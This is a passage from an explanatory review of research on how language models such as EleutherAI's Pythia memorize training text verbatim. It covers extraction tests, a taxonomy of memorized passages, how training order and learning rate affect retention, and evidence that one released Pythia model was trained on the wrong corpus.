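The test also seems noisy. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, sampled passages from EleutherAI's published lists and found that the models failed to reproduce 10–20% of them. They attribute the failures to small numerical differences between computer systems, which can change the output when two tokens are almost equally probable. On this evidence, a Pythia model might reproduce on one system only 80–90% of the passages it reproduced on another, which is not much better than the 6.9-billion-parameter model's recall.

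### Earlier signs of memorization

A model may have memorized much of a passage before it can reproduce all of it. Eichin and colleagues studied 128 passages for each Pythia model, half of which the finished model had memorized. After 10,000 steps, or 7% of training, the 1-billion-parameter model already predicted more than 80% of the tokens in the memorized passages correctly, almost twice the share in the other passages.

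A simple classifier predicted which passages the finished model would memorize. Using only the 1-billion-parameter model's loss on each passage at step 10,000, it was right 84.4% of the time. With added measurements of how training affects the passage, it was right 90.6% of the time at step 10,000 and 96.1% at step 40,000. For the 6.9-billion-parameter model at step 10,000, the extra measurements raised accuracy from 77.3% to 88.3%.

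These measurements come from splitting the effect of one training update on a passage's loss into three factors:

change in loss = −(sensitivity of the loss × size of the update × alignment)

Sensitivity is how strongly the passage's loss responds to changes in the parameters. Alignment is the cosine of the angle between the update and the direction that would most improve the model's prediction of the passage. It is positive if the update improves that prediction and negative if it worsens it.

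Eichin and colleagues simulated updates at each checkpoint because they could not replay the original training. Updates from a memorized passage itself were unusually well aligned with the change needed to memorize it. The average alignment was 0.3 to 0.4 for memorized passages with more than five copies and about 0.25 for rarer ones, compared with 0.18 for passages that were not memorized. Updates from other training data tended to undo the memorization of the frequent passages but had almost no effect on the rare ones. This may be why some passages need many copies while others stay memorized with only a few.

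The classifier looks more promising than the all-or-nothing forecasts, but it was tested on an artificial sample. In practice only a percent or two of passages are memorized. At the 12-billion model's rate of 1.6%, a classifier that was right about 90.6% of both memorized and unmemorized passages would raise about six false alarms for every memorized passage it caught. An engineer who cares mainly about recall might accept that. The sample was also small, at 128 passages, and excluded program code and simple patterns. The calculations take too much computation to run on a whole corpus, but they might still be practical for a short list of sensitive texts.

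Chen and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict whether each token of a model's output would match the training text. It was right for about 80% of tokens, but it got every token right in only about 6% of 32-token passages. It relied on the trained model's internal states, so it couldn't be used to forecast memorization before training.

### Recitation, reconstruction and recollection

A list of memorized passages includes Bible verses, software licences and rows of consecutive numbers, and there is no reason to expect one explanation for all of them. Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, divide the passages memorized by the deduplicated Pythia models into three classes:

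- **Recitation** is the reproduction of text with more than five duplicates in the Pile. Typical examples are licences, website boilerplate and Bible verses.
- **Reconstruction** is the completion of a predictable pattern. The study counts only text that repeats a short sequence or contains numbers that go up in regular steps, such as a list running from 181 to 202.
- **Recollection** is everything else, meaning text that is rare and doesn't follow either of these patterns.

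The cutoff of five comes from the data. Memorized passages usually have lower perplexity than other passages, meaning the model is less uncertain about each token. This gap was largest for text with six duplicates and almost disappeared for heavily duplicated text.

To test the classes, Prashanth and colleagues predicted whether a passage was memorized from features such as its duplicate count, its perplexity and the frequency of its tokens. They compared one statistical model for all passages with a set of three, one for each class. They also had a computer search for the best way to split the passages into three groups by one or two features. Their own classes gave the most accurate predictions overall, although many of the rare passages predicted to be memorized were not.

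The features also had different effects in each class. Extra copies made rare text more likely to be memorized but made little difference for text with more than five duplicates. Rare text was less likely to be memorized if it contained unusual tokens. The classes are therefore useful for describing memorization, but better predictions do not prove that a model stores the three kinds of text in different ways. The method also cannot forecast memorization before training, because it uses the trained model's perplexity.

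All three classes grow with model size and with training, but at very different rates:

| Class | Finished 70-million model | 12-billion model after 16% of training | Finished 12-billion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recitation | 362,550 (88.1%) | 137,681 (84.3%) | 1,566,369 (83.7%) |
| Reconstruction | 30,430 (7.4%) | 7,960 (4.9%) | 55,114 (2.9%) |
| Recollection | 18,468 (4.5%) | 17,777 (10.9%) | 249,733 (13.3%) |

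The largest model recollects 13.5 times as many passages as the smallest, but it recites only 4.3 times as many and reconstructs 1.8 times as many. Even a very small model can continue a row of numbers, so extra size helps little with reconstruction.

Between the table's two checkpoints of the 12-billion-parameter model, the amount of text processed grew about sixfold. Reconstruction grew roughly in line with that, at sevenfold, while recitation grew elevenfold and recollection fourteenfold. The second epoch explains some of the later growth, because the model was training on the same rare passages again. But recollection was already growing faster than the amount of text before the second epoch began.

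The percentages given here for the finished 12-billion-parameter model are recalculated from the study's own counts, because the printed percentages (84.56%, 4.10% and 11.34%) do not match those counts. The printed percentages make reconstruction seem to jump near the end of training, and Prashanth and colleagues suggest that the model suddenly learned more complex patterns. According to the counts, reconstruction's share continued to fall.

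Recollection is the most worrying class for privacy because it suggests that a model can memorize text after seeing it only a few times. But the study counted only exact duplicates. Its examples include a Bible passage with four copies and a court ruling with five, and such texts circulate in many slightly different versions. Shilov and colleagues' experiments with near-copies suggest that some apparent recollection may be recitation of text that the model saw many times in other versions.

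### Simple, repeated or both

These studies cannot show why a model reproduces a particular passage. A software licence may be easy to memorize because it appears thousands of times, because its wording is formulaic, or both. These causes often occur together because people tend to copy boilerplate. The taxonomy gives each passage only one label, which doesn't show how much each cause contributed. Separating them would require an experiment that varies the number of copies while keeping the text the same, and none of these studies did that.

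Researchers can measure how often a model reproduces text it never trained on. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) tested the 32-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 from articles written after its training data ended. They gave the model 50 tokens of each passage and checked whether it reproduced the tokens that followed. With a 10-token continuation, it reproduced 7.54% of the training passages and about 1.84% of the new ones, so about a quarter of the apparent memorization at that length could be due to predictable text. With a 50-token continuation, it reproduced 0.74% of the training passages and almost none of the new ones.

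This supports using long continuations, but the 32 tokens used in the Pythia tests fall between the two lengths. Cooper and colleagues' results are also for encyclopedia articles, which are less predictable than code and lists. The comparison gives a rate for a whole group of passages, so it can't show whether a particular match is due to memorization.

A model can still complete memorized sequences after they are removed from its training data. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) identified 76,648 sequences of 50 tokens that a 304-million-parameter model had memorized, and filtered them out of the data for a new model. The new model still completed 48% of them. When the filter removed all text that shared a 20-token run with the sequences, the figure fell to 10%, and with 5-token runs to under 2%.

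Cooper and colleagues object that training a model on near-copies of a sequence is effectively training it on the sequence. The steep fall under stricter filters supports this objection, although stricter filters also remove examples from which a model could learn the general pattern. Extraction of a long passage of ordinary prose is therefore good evidence of memorization, but the model may have learned the passage from a near-copy.

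### How often models reproduce training text under ordinary prompts

These tests all give the model the exact beginning of a passage, which few users would do by chance. In *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) measure how much training text a model reproduces when the prompt isn't designed to extract it, which they call memorization propensity.

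They tested three models whose training data is public: Comma, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on openly licensed text; DFM Decoder, a version of Comma trained further, mostly on Danish; and Olmo 3 32B. They generated 10,000 outputs for each kind of prompt and searched the training data for matches. They checked DFM Decoder separately against its English and Danish data, so the table gives the range across four comparisons.

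| Prompt | Outputs containing at least 50 consecutive tokens of training text |
|---|---|
| An everyday sentence | 0.4–0.9% |
| A sentence from a new source similar to the training data | 1.4–2.8% |
| The first 50 tokens of a training document | 9.0–13.6% |
| No prompt | 1.9–41.4% |

Ordinary sentences rarely led to long copies. With no prompt at all, however, Olmo 3 copied in 41.4% of its outputs, over four times as often as when it was given real beginnings. Comma also copied more without a prompt. Barmina and colleagues express such comparisons as a propensity score:

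propensity score = rate under ordinary prompts / (rate under ordinary prompts + rate with exact beginnings)

A score of 0.5 means both kinds of prompt produce the same amount of copying. For long matches, scores ranged from 0.04 to 0.22 with sentence prompts, and Olmo 3 scored 0.82 with no prompt.

Most of the text copied without a prompt was boilerplate. For Olmo 3, 72 of the 100 matches that Barmina and colleagues examined were code or coding exercises. Duplication doesn't explain all of the copying, because Comma still copied passages that occur only once in the training data in 6.6% of outputs without a prompt and 5.1% of outputs when given real beginnings.

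The exact-beginning test probably detects less memorization because it starts from randomly chosen documents, most of which the model hasn't memorized. Without a prompt, the model can produce whatever text is most probable. Even when Barmina and colleagues supplied a real beginning, the model produced that document's next 50 tokens only 1.0–2.2% of the time. Most of the long matches came from other documents, and EleutherAI's test would not have counted those matches.

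The sentence prompts are closest of these to normal use, but they were not real user requests. All three models were also base models, which have not had the further training that turns a language model into a chat assistant. That training could make copying more or less common.

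## Does it matter when a text is seen? Three tests on the same models

Developers decide the order in which a model trains on its data. If models retain late text better than early text, a developer could lower the risk of a leak by placing sensitive documents early in training, without removing them. Pythia is well suited to testing this because its data order is random and public.

Three groups have tested whether it matters when a model sees a text during training, and their answers seem to conflict. Biderman and colleagues concluded in the Pythia paper that order has little effect on memorization. A year later, Lesci and colleagues found that models retain the most recent text best. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) showed that training order leaves a detectable trace in the finished model.

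### Counting memorized passages per batch

The Pythia team expected the order of the training data to matter. Several members thought that a transformer, the kind of neural network used for Pythia and most other language models, first adds new information and then gradually integrates it with what it has already learned. On that view, a finished model has had less time to integrate text it saw late in training and should be more likely to reproduce that text word for word.

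Biderman and colleagues took the sequences that the 12-billion-parameter models reproduced in the 32-token test and looked at where they fell in the training data. They divided the data, in training order, into batches of 512 sequences and counted the memorized sequences in each batch. If memorized sequences turn up independently and at a constant rate, these counts follow a Poisson distribution:

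P(k memorized sequences in a batch) = λᵏ × e^(−λ) / k!

Here λ is the average number per batch. The team compared the counts with the best-fitting Poisson distribution on a quantile-quantile plot, which plots the sorted observed values against the values the distribution predicts. If the fit is good, the points lie on a straight line. The fit was extremely good for both the standard and the deduplicated model, so the team concluded that developers cannot prevent memorization by moving text to the beginning or end of training.

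This evidence is much weaker than it looks. The standard model memorized 1.62% of its sequences, so a batch of 512 contains 8.3 memorized sequences on average. The variance of a Poisson distribution equals its mean, so the standard deviation is √8.3, or 2.9. If the model memorized 5% more sequences from the second half of training than from the first, the two halves would average about 8.1 and 8.5 per batch, while single batches in either half would commonly contain from 3 to 14. Combining the halves would raise the standard deviation of the counts by about a quarter of one percent, which is too little to see on a plot.

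Comparing the averages of the two halves would be far more sensitive. The run contains 286,000 batches of this size, or 143,000 in each half, so the standard error of the difference between the averages is:

√(8.3/143,000 + 8.3/143,000) ≈ 0.011

The difference of 0.41 is about 38 times as large. We could therefore use the same counts that look Poisson on the plot to establish a 5% effect beyond reasonable doubt. EleutherAI has published its lists of memorized sequences, so this comparison would be easy to make.

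The plot is so insensitive because sorting the counts discards the order of the batches. Shuffling all 286,000 batches would give exactly the same plot. A trend over training could show up only indirectly, by spreading the counts more than chance would. Even a formal test of the spread would put a 5% difference only about two standard errors from what chance predicts.

The plot does rule out very large effects. If the model had memorized twice as much from the second half as from the first, the standard deviation would be about 4.0 instead of 2.9, and the points would fall clearly off the line.

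### Difference-in-differences

Lesci and colleagues measured counterfactual memorization, which is how much training on a text improves a model's prediction of that text. The simplest estimate compares the model's log-likelihood on texts it trained on with its log-likelihood on held-out texts. This works only if the two groups are equally hard to predict. They may not be, because EleutherAI deduplicated the training data but not the held-out data, and even two random samples differ somewhat.

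The team therefore used difference-in-differences, a method that economists use to evaluate policies. To estimate how a higher minimum wage affects employment, an economist might compare the change in employment in the state that raised it with the change over the same period in a state that didn't. The two states can have different levels of employment to begin with. For language models, the estimate is:

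M(g, c) = [Y(g, c) − Y(g, g−1)] − [Y(h, c) − Y(h, g−1)]

Y(g, c) is the average log-likelihood at checkpoint c of the texts that the model trained on at step g. The letter h stands for the held-out texts, and g−1 is the last checkpoint before the model trained on the group. An example with invented numbers:

| | Before training on the group | At a later checkpoint | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts in the group | −5,000 | −4,950 | +50 |
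| Held-out texts | −5,100 | −5,060 | +40 |

The model improved by 40 on texts it never trained on, because it got better at English. It improved by 50 on the group of texts it did train on, so the estimate of memorization is 10. Comparing the two groups only at the later checkpoint would have given 110, but 100 of that difference existed before the model trained on the group. Over a sequence of about 2,000 tokens, an effect of 10 makes each token only half a percent more probable.

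The method rests on two assumptions. The first, called parallel trends, is that if the model had not trained on the group, its predictions of those texts would have improved as much as its predictions of the held-out texts. This is easier to satisfy than equal difficulty, and the random data order makes it plausible. The second, called no anticipation, is that training on a text has no effect before it happens. This can fail because a copy of the text may have appeared at an earlier step, and the estimate would then include only what the latest copy added. Lesci and colleagues used the deduplicated models to reduce this problem, although many near-copies survive deduplication. They also based their main results on the first 95,000 steps, because the models start going through the same documents again soon afterwards.

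Difference-in-differences is also more precise than the simple comparison. Some texts are much harder to predict than others, and they tend to stay harder from one checkpoint to the next, so subtracting a text's earlier log-likelihood removes most of this variation. If r is the correlation between the two measurements of a text, the variance of the estimate is 2(1 − r) times that of the simple comparison. With r = 0.99, for example, the standard error is about a seventh as large.

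Measuring every sequence at every checkpoint would have taken too much compute, so the team took a sample. It grouped the training texts by 1,000-step interval between checkpoints, then picked 10 batches at random from each group and 10 sequences from each batch. This gave 14,300 training sequences, and the team added 2,000 held-out ones. For each of six model sizes, it measured all of these sequences at 96 checkpoints, from step 0 to step 95,000, for a total of almost 1.6 million measurements per model.

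### How memorization changes after training on a text

Lesci and colleagues use the term "instantaneous memorization" for the effect of training on a group of texts, measured at the first checkpoint afterward. They found it throughout training, though it was stronger early on. The name is slightly misleading because the model trained on each text an average of about 500 steps before that checkpoint and may already have forgotten some of it.

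Persistent memorization is the effect of training on a text, measured at later checkpoints. It declined at first but levelled off about 25,000 steps after that training. Smaller models retained less, and the 70-million-parameter model had no detectable persistent memorization.

Residual memorization is what remains at the last checkpoint, here step 95,000. It was highest for the last groups the model trained on, which is the recency effect. For many earlier groups, the estimate was not statistically different from zero, and Lesci and colleagues describe these texts as forgotten. That may be too strong, because each group contained only 100 sequences, so a small effect could easily go undetected. When the researchers averaged over groups to get the persistent estimates, some memorization remained in the larger models well after 25,000 steps.

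They recommend putting sensitive text early in training so that the model forgets it. Biderman and colleagues also recommended this, but so that developers can find out before the run ends whether the model has memorized the text.

Lesci and colleagues found that the pattern of memorization over training was similar across model sizes, and that the 410-million-parameter model's pattern predicted the 12-billion-parameter model's well. This is consistent with the poor forecasts in the extraction studies, because those studies tried to predict individual passages, while Lesci and colleagues predicted averages over groups of texts, which is much easier.

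### The learning-rate explanation

Lesci and colleagues suggest that the learning rate causes the recency effect. When the rate is high, each update changes the parameters more, so new text has a strong effect but also overwrites more of what the model learned before. Late in training the rate is low, so new text has a weaker effect, but later updates erase less of it. This would explain why instantaneous memorization is strongest early in training and residual memorization is strongest for text seen late.

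Pythia alone can't confirm this. All its models used the same kind of schedule, in which the learning rate falls during training, so the effect of a low learning rate is hard to separate from the effect of seeing a text late. Late text would have some advantage even with a constant learning rate, because fewer updates come after it.

The explanation also casts doubt on one of the team's other conclusions, that memorization lasts longer in larger models. Pythia's smallest model had a peak learning rate more than eight times that of its largest. If high learning rates cause forgetting, the small models would have forgotten more even if size made no difference.

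To separate these factors, researchers have to train models with different schedules. Bergsma, Dey and Hestness, of the chip company Cerebras, did this in *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025). After each run, they measured the finished model's loss on every training batch and plotted it against the batch's position in training. The batches are random samples of the same data, so a lower loss at some position means the model better retained what it learned there.

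In one experiment, a 610-million-parameter model trained at a high learning rate for 70% of its run, then at 1% of that rate. It retained text seen before the drop best and text seen after it less well, so a low learning rate does not simply protect recent text. The updates after the drop were too small to erase much of the earlier text or to teach the model much about the new text. When the learning rate instead fell steadily to zero, retention was best for text seen slightly before the end of training.

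These results support the learning-rate explanation but change its prediction for the very end of a run. The model best retains text that it trains on late enough to avoid most of the overwriting, but while the learning rate is still high enough for the text to have an effect. Bergsma and colleagues cite Llama 3 as a practical example. Meta tried training on sets of maths problems at the very end of the run, which helped the 8-billion-parameter model but not the 405-billion-parameter one. For the large model, that stage lasted only about three steps, with a learning rate close to zero.

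Bergsma and colleagues also derived a formula for the whole curve. In AdamW, the standard training algorithm for language models, each step shrinks all the parameters by a tiny fraction, known as weight decay, and then adds a new update. The weight of update i in the finished model is therefore:

cᵢ = ηᵢλ × (1 − ηᵢ₊₁λ) × (1 − ηᵢ₊₂λ) × … × (1 − η_Tλ)

Here ηᵢ is the learning rate at step i, λ is the strength of the weight decay, and T is the last step. The first factor is how strongly the update is written, and the others are how much of it weight decay later removes. This turned out not to be enough, because early updates faded faster than it predicts. An update that suited the model at one point becomes less useful as training on other text changes the rest of the parameters. Bergsma and colleagues therefore added a second term:

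predicted loss (rescaled) = 1 − √c × tᵐ

The variable t is the fraction of training completed when the model reached the batch. The exponent m, estimated from small models, controls how quickly early updates lose their value. The predicted curves correlated with the measured ones at about 0.98 for models of up to 3.3 billion parameters.

Applying the first formula to Pythia suggests that most of the forgetting in the 12-billion-parameter model comes from training on other text. With that model's learning rate and Pythia's weight decay of 0.01, weight decay removes less than a tenth of an early update over the whole run. In the 70-million-parameter model, whose learning rate is much higher, weight decay alone removes about half.

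The learning rate is probably not the only influence. The position paper *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* cites evidence that models absorb text most readily 10–20% of the way through training. The learning rate usually peaks well before that, so if nothing else mattered, absorption should peak earlier too. The paper suggests that a model may need some competence in a language before it can store passages word for word, and that other data seen at the same time competes for capacity.

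### Correlating likelihood with training order

Kuditipudi and colleagues used training order to test whether one language model derives from another. Suppose Alice releases a model and suspects that Bob's chatbot is a modified copy of it. If Alice shuffled her training data, a model that Bob trained independently should be unrelated to the order in which hers processed the texts. If Bob's model tends to assign higher probabilities to the texts that came later in Alice's run, it almost certainly derives from hers. The researchers call this kind of memorization palimpsestic, after parchments that people scraped and reused but still carry traces of the earlier writing.

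For a random sample of training sequences, they record the step tᵢ at which the model trained on sequence xᵢ, and the log-likelihood that the suspected model gives it. The test statistic is Spearman's rank correlation between the two:

φ = ρ(log p(xᵢ), tᵢ)

This is 1 if every later sequence has a higher likelihood than every earlier one, and close to 0 if order makes no difference.

The difficulty is that some texts are much easier to predict than others, and these differences are far larger than any effect of timing. Kuditipudi and colleagues reduce them by subtracting the log-likelihood from a reference model:

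φ = ρ(log p(xᵢ) − log p_ref(xᵢ), tᵢ)

The reference model must be independent of the training order being tested, and ideally the same texts should be easy or hard for both models. A Pythia model's twin meets both conditions because it trained on much of the same text in a different random order.

To see how much the choice of reference matters, the team tested the deduplicated 6.9-billion-parameter model with several references, using 20 million tokens of training text each time. The p-value is the probability of getting a correlation at least this strong by chance.

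| Reference model | p-value |
|---|---|
| None | 0.21 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 0.008 |
| Pythia, 160 million | 0.001 |
| Pythia, 1.4 billion | 8 × 10⁻¹² |
| Pythia, 6.9 billion (the twin) | 8 × 10⁻²⁰ |

The test found overwhelming evidence that the model had trained on this data in this order when it used the paired model as a reference, but no convincing evidence when it used no reference model.

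The correlations were tiny, typically between 0.001 and 0.1, but they can still be highly significant because the samples are large. With n sequences, a correlation of ρ is about ρ × √n standard errors from zero. With 100,000 sequences, a correlation of 0.01 is therefore about 3 standard errors from zero, and one of 0.08 is about 25. The p-values are also unusually trustworthy because their validity depends only on the data having been shuffled at random, not on what the texts are like.

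The next table gives the main results for three sizes of Pythia. The approximate correlations follow from the p-values and the sample size of 100,000 sequences.

| Model | p-value for its own data order | Approximate correlation | p-value for its twin's data order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion, standard | 1 × 10⁻²³ | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| 1.4 billion, deduplicated | 5 × 10⁻²³ | 0.03 | 0.96 |
| 6.9 billion, standard | 4 × 10⁻¹⁴² | 0.08 | not reported |
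| 6.9 billion, deduplicated | 8 × 10⁻¹³⁵ | 0.08 | not reported |
| 12 billion, standard | 1 × 10⁻¹⁸⁴ | 0.09 | 0.95 |
| 12 billion, deduplicated | 8 × 10⁻¹⁵⁸ | 0.08 | 0.93 |

As a check, the last column compares each model with its twin's data order. As expected, the models show no sign of that order, even though the texts are largely the same. The test is reliable enough that it also exposed a mislabelled model in the Pythia release.

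A p-value of 10⁻¹³⁵ shows that an effect exists but doesn't measure its size. With a correlation of 0.08, the later of two randomly chosen training texts will have the higher score about 53% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This effect is far too weak to reveal when a model trained on any particular text.

But the trace lasts through much later training. Kuditipudi and colleagues took the deduplicated 6.9-billion-parameter model at step 140,000 and tested it only on text from before step 70,000. After 70,000 further steps, they could still detect the order in which the model had seen that text, with a p-value of 2 × 10⁻⁶⁶. The trace also survived most of the additional training that people had given Pythia models to turn them into assistants. Of more than 40 modified Pythia and OLMo models, only six had a p-value above about 10⁻⁸.

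The effect seems weaker in models that train on more data. For the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model, which trained on trillions of tokens, a test on a million sequences gave a p-value of 5 × 10⁻¹⁵. That implies a correlation of about 0.008, a tenth of the figure for Pythia's 6.9-billion-parameter models. Bergsma and colleagues also found that differences in retention shrank as data per parameter grew. However, OLMo-2 has no twin like Pythia's to serve as a reference, which may account for part of the difference.

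### Why the three answers differ

The second and third tests both show that models retain later text better, and their remaining differences are mostly about statistical power. Lesci and colleagues estimated a separate effect for each group of 100 sequences, which shows how retention varies over training but leaves each estimate noisy. Kuditipudi and colleagues combined 100,000 sequences into a single number, which can reveal a much weaker trend but can't show whether retention rises steadily or only near the end.

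If memorization stops declining after 25,000 steps, the order of text seen 70,000 or more steps ago should hardly matter, yet Kuditipudi and colleagues could still detect it. The decline may continue too slowly to show up in the smaller sample. Text from the very start of training may also leave especially little trace, because the model could barely predict English then.

The Pythia paper's result differs partly because of how the team measured memorization. A small rise in the probability of every token rarely changes which token is most probable, so the 32-token test would miss most of the effects that Lesci and colleagues measured. When they repeated their analysis using the share of tokens the model predicts correctly, a measure closer to the Pythia team's, most of the instantaneous memorization disappeared from the results for the 410-million-parameter model.

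Duplicates probably matter even more. About 84% of the passages the deduplicated 12-billion-parameter model memorized are recitation, meaning text with more than five copies. Each copy counts separately, and random shuffling spreads the copies evenly over training, so these passages produce a constant rate no matter how strongly order affects text the model sees only once. If the model memorized 30% more of the remaining passages from the second half of training than from the first, the overall difference would be only about 5%, too small to show on the plot.

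So the three results are compatible. Training order has a small but real effect on how well Pythia models predict the average training text. It has no large effect on the total number of passages they reproduce word for word, but it could still have a considerable effect on rare passages, which are the main concern for privacy. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* cites 2024 research that found a spike in memorization for text near the end of training, while earlier text was gradually forgotten unless it appeared again. Testing this properly for rare text requires inserting chosen passages at known stages of training, as the Hubble team later did.

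A developer may well reduce the risk of memorization by moving a document that occurs once to an early stage of training. If the document is widely repeated, moving one copy will achieve almost nothing unless all the other copies move too.

### How updates write and erase memorized text

None of the three tests shows how later training erases a text. Eichin and colleagues examined this in the September 2026 study that also produced the early classifier for memorized passages. They split the change in a passage's loss at each step into a sum:

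change in loss = effects of each sequence in the batch + effect of momentum + effect of weight decay

Momentum is the part of an update that carries over from previous steps. Each effect again depends on sensitivity, update size and alignment.

The formula is exact, but Eichin and colleagues had to approximate some of its inputs. EleutherAI did not release the training algorithm's internal records, so the team left out momentum and estimated the typical size of recent updates from a sample of text. They simulated updates using a batch from the end of Pythia's training data, with the passages of interest added.

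In the 1-billion-parameter model, the loss on passages that the finished model memorized separated from the loss on other passages within the first 1% of training, by step 256 for frequent passages and by step 1,000 for rare ones. Almost half of the memorized passages in the sample were fully extractable by about the middle of the run.

Updates from other text helped the model predict frequent passages up to step 128, while it was still learning the basics of the language. From step 256 onward, those updates made its predictions of these passages worse, and the effect grew until the end of training. Weight decay also made the predictions worse. The model apparently keeps forgetting these passages and relearning them from new copies. This fits the constant rate in the Pythia paper, because the timing of any one copy matters little if copies appear throughout training.

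Other text had almost no such opposing effect on rare memorized passages, and the effect of weight decay on them fell to almost nothing in the second half of training.

These results don't show that rare text is generally safe from forgetting. Eichin and colleagues chose passages that the finished model could still reproduce, which excluded any it had learned and then lost. The simulated updates also come at fixed checkpoints, whether or not the model has just trained on the passage, so they provide little information about the decline that Lesci and colleagues observed in the first 25,000 steps after training on a text. A direct test would follow rare passages from the step at which the model actually trained on them.

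The study also provides some evidence that larger models forget less. The opposition from other text and from weight decay weakened as model size increased, and in the largest models weight decay slightly favoured the memorized passages. These measurements concern the direction of the updates, not their size, so Pythia's lower learning rates for larger models can't directly produce this result. They could still affect it indirectly, because the learning rate also shapes the path a model takes through training.

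Much of both the writing and the erasing happens in the model's lowest layers, which process the text first. To check that they had found where the passages were stored, Eichin and colleagues set to zero the parameters that contributed most to memorization. In the 1-billion-parameter model, zeroing about 0.002% of the parameters outside the embeddings (the table that turns tokens into numbers) stopped the model from reproducing any of the 64 memorized passages and raised its loss on other text by less than 0.1.

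The team could choose suitable parameters to remove using only measurements up to step 2,000, but then had to remove about ten times as many. Models of up to 1 billion parameters also lost most of their memorized passages when the team disabled a single attention head, one of the components that copy information between positions in a text. The team found no single head with this effect in models of 1.4 billion parameters or more.

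## Errors in the released twins

These comparisons all assume that EleutherAI's files contain the models their names suggest. For Pythia's 2.8-billion-parameter pair, that is almost certainly false. The model published as pythia-2.8b-deduped appears to have been trained on the standard Pile, and some of the files published as its standard twin are copies of that same model. A few other sizes have smaller problems.

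### Evidence from the data order

Kuditipudi and colleagues came across the error while using their data-order test. A very small p-value in this test means that the model almost certainly trained on the tested corpus in the tested order.

| Published model | p-value for the standard order | p-value for the deduplicated order |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8 billion, deduplicated | 1 × 10⁻⁶⁰ | 0.91 |
| 2.8 billion, standard | 5 × 10⁻⁶² | 0.35 |
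| 2.8 billion, deduplicated, older version | 0.73 | 3 × 10⁻⁷⁹ |

The 2.8-billion-parameter deduplicated model shows no trace of the deduplicated training order and a very clear trace of the standard one. The p-value for the standard order implies a correlation of about 0.05, between those for the 1.4-billion and 6.9-billion models, as we would expect if the model had been trained on the standard data. The twins at 1.4, 6.9 and 12 billion parameters all matched the order of the data they were supposed to be trained on.

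The older version in the table dates from before EleutherAI retrained the whole suite to remove inconsistencies between sizes. EleutherAI kept the original models available under names ending in "v0". The older deduplicated model passes the test, so the error arose during the retraining or when EleutherAI uploaded the results. The upload history on the *pythia-2.8b-deduped* page (2023) of Hugging Face, the website where EleutherAI publishes its models, shows that the current weights date from 3 April 2023. Studies that have used pythia-2.8b-deduped since then have probably used the wrong model.

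The test can't show how the mistake happened. The training run may have read the wrong data, or someone may have uploaded the standard model under the wrong name. In the second case, EleutherAI's own results for this size could still be correct if it computed them from its internal files.

### Retraining the model

*Learning (to reproduce Pythia 2.8b) pretraining* repeated the start of the training run on each version of the Pile and measured which result came closer to EleutherAI's published checkpoint. Both runs started from the published step 0 weights, which removed one source of random variation.

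The study used two measures, both of which treat each model's parameters as one long list of numbers. Cosine similarity is 1 if the two lists point in exactly the same direction. The straight-line distance between the lists is 0 if the models are identical.

EleutherAI had trained the model on 64 GPUs. The author had 8 or 16, so each GPU processed its share of a batch in several rounds and added up the results. Computers round the result of each addition, so grouping the additions differently produces slightly different weights, and these differences build up over training.

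| Run | Similarity, standard Pile | Similarity, deduplicated Pile | Distance, standard Pile | Distance, deduplicated Pile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8 billion, 16 A40 GPUs, 8 rounds | 0.999994 | 0.999992 | 2.36 | 2.63 |
| 2.8 billion, 8 A40 GPUs, 16 rounds | 0.999992 | 0.999990 | 2.72 | 3.00 |
| 2.8 billion, 8 A40 GPUs, 32 rounds | 0.999984 | 0.999982 | 3.75 | 3.93 |
| 2.8 billion, 8 A100 GPUs, 8 rounds | 0.999992 | 0.999990 | 2.69 | 3.01 |
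| 70-million control, step 128 | 0.999778 | 0.999869 | 5.06 | 3.89 |
| 70-million control, step 1,000 | 0.922152 | 0.932638 | 121.67 | 113.34 |

The similarities for the 2.8-billion-parameter models are all close to 1 because the models share their starting weights and have not moved far from them, so the distances are more informative. In all four setups, training on the deduplicated Pile ended 5–12% further from the published "deduplicated" weights than training on the standard Pile. The control used the 70-million-parameter deduplicated model, which nobody suspects of being mislabelled. There, training on the standard Pile ended further from the published weights, by 30% at step 128 and 7% at step 1,000.

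No run reproduced the published weights exactly. The number of rounds affected the distance from those weights more than the corpus did, and the type of GPU made almost no difference. On the same eight A40 GPUs, going from 16 rounds to 32 raised the distance for the standard Pile from 2.72 to 3.75, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

Another of the author's tests is a further reason for caution, because it shows that shuffling the right corpus differently can produce a larger distance. A 70-million-parameter model trained on the deduplicated Pile in a different order was 5.14 from the published weights at step 128, slightly further than the model trained on the standard Pile.

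The author also compared later checkpoints of the suspect model with the two older 2.8-billion-parameter models. The suspect model was closer to the older standard model at all four checkpoints. At the end of training, its similarity to that model was 0.456, against 0.418 for the other older model, though the author calls this signal extremely noisy. The author describes the whole investigation as "convincing but not conclusive".

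That is a fair description of the retraining on its own, but the data-order test makes the case much stronger. Kuditipudi and colleagues tested the finished model, while the retraining suggests that the early checkpoints were also trained on the standard Pile.

### Copies among the uploaded files

While choosing a starting checkpoint, the same author found that EleutherAI had uploaded the 2.8-billion-parameter pair five times and that several of the uploads were corrupt.

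| Upload | Standard model | Deduplicated model |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Original models, then called 2.7b | No fault found | No fault found |
| 2. The same models, renamed 2.8b-v0 | No fault found | No fault found |
| 3. First upload in the format of EleutherAI's training software | Every checkpoint is a copy of the finished model from upload 1 | Same fault |
| 4. Retrained models in that format | All checkpoints are the same, and almost identical to the finished deduplicated model | Files intact |
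| 5. Retrained models in the format most researchers use | Two kinds of file have the fault from upload 4; in a third, each checkpoint is a copy of the deduplicated model at the same step | Files intact |

"Intact" here means that the files form a normal series of checkpoints, although they apparently come from training on the wrong corpus.

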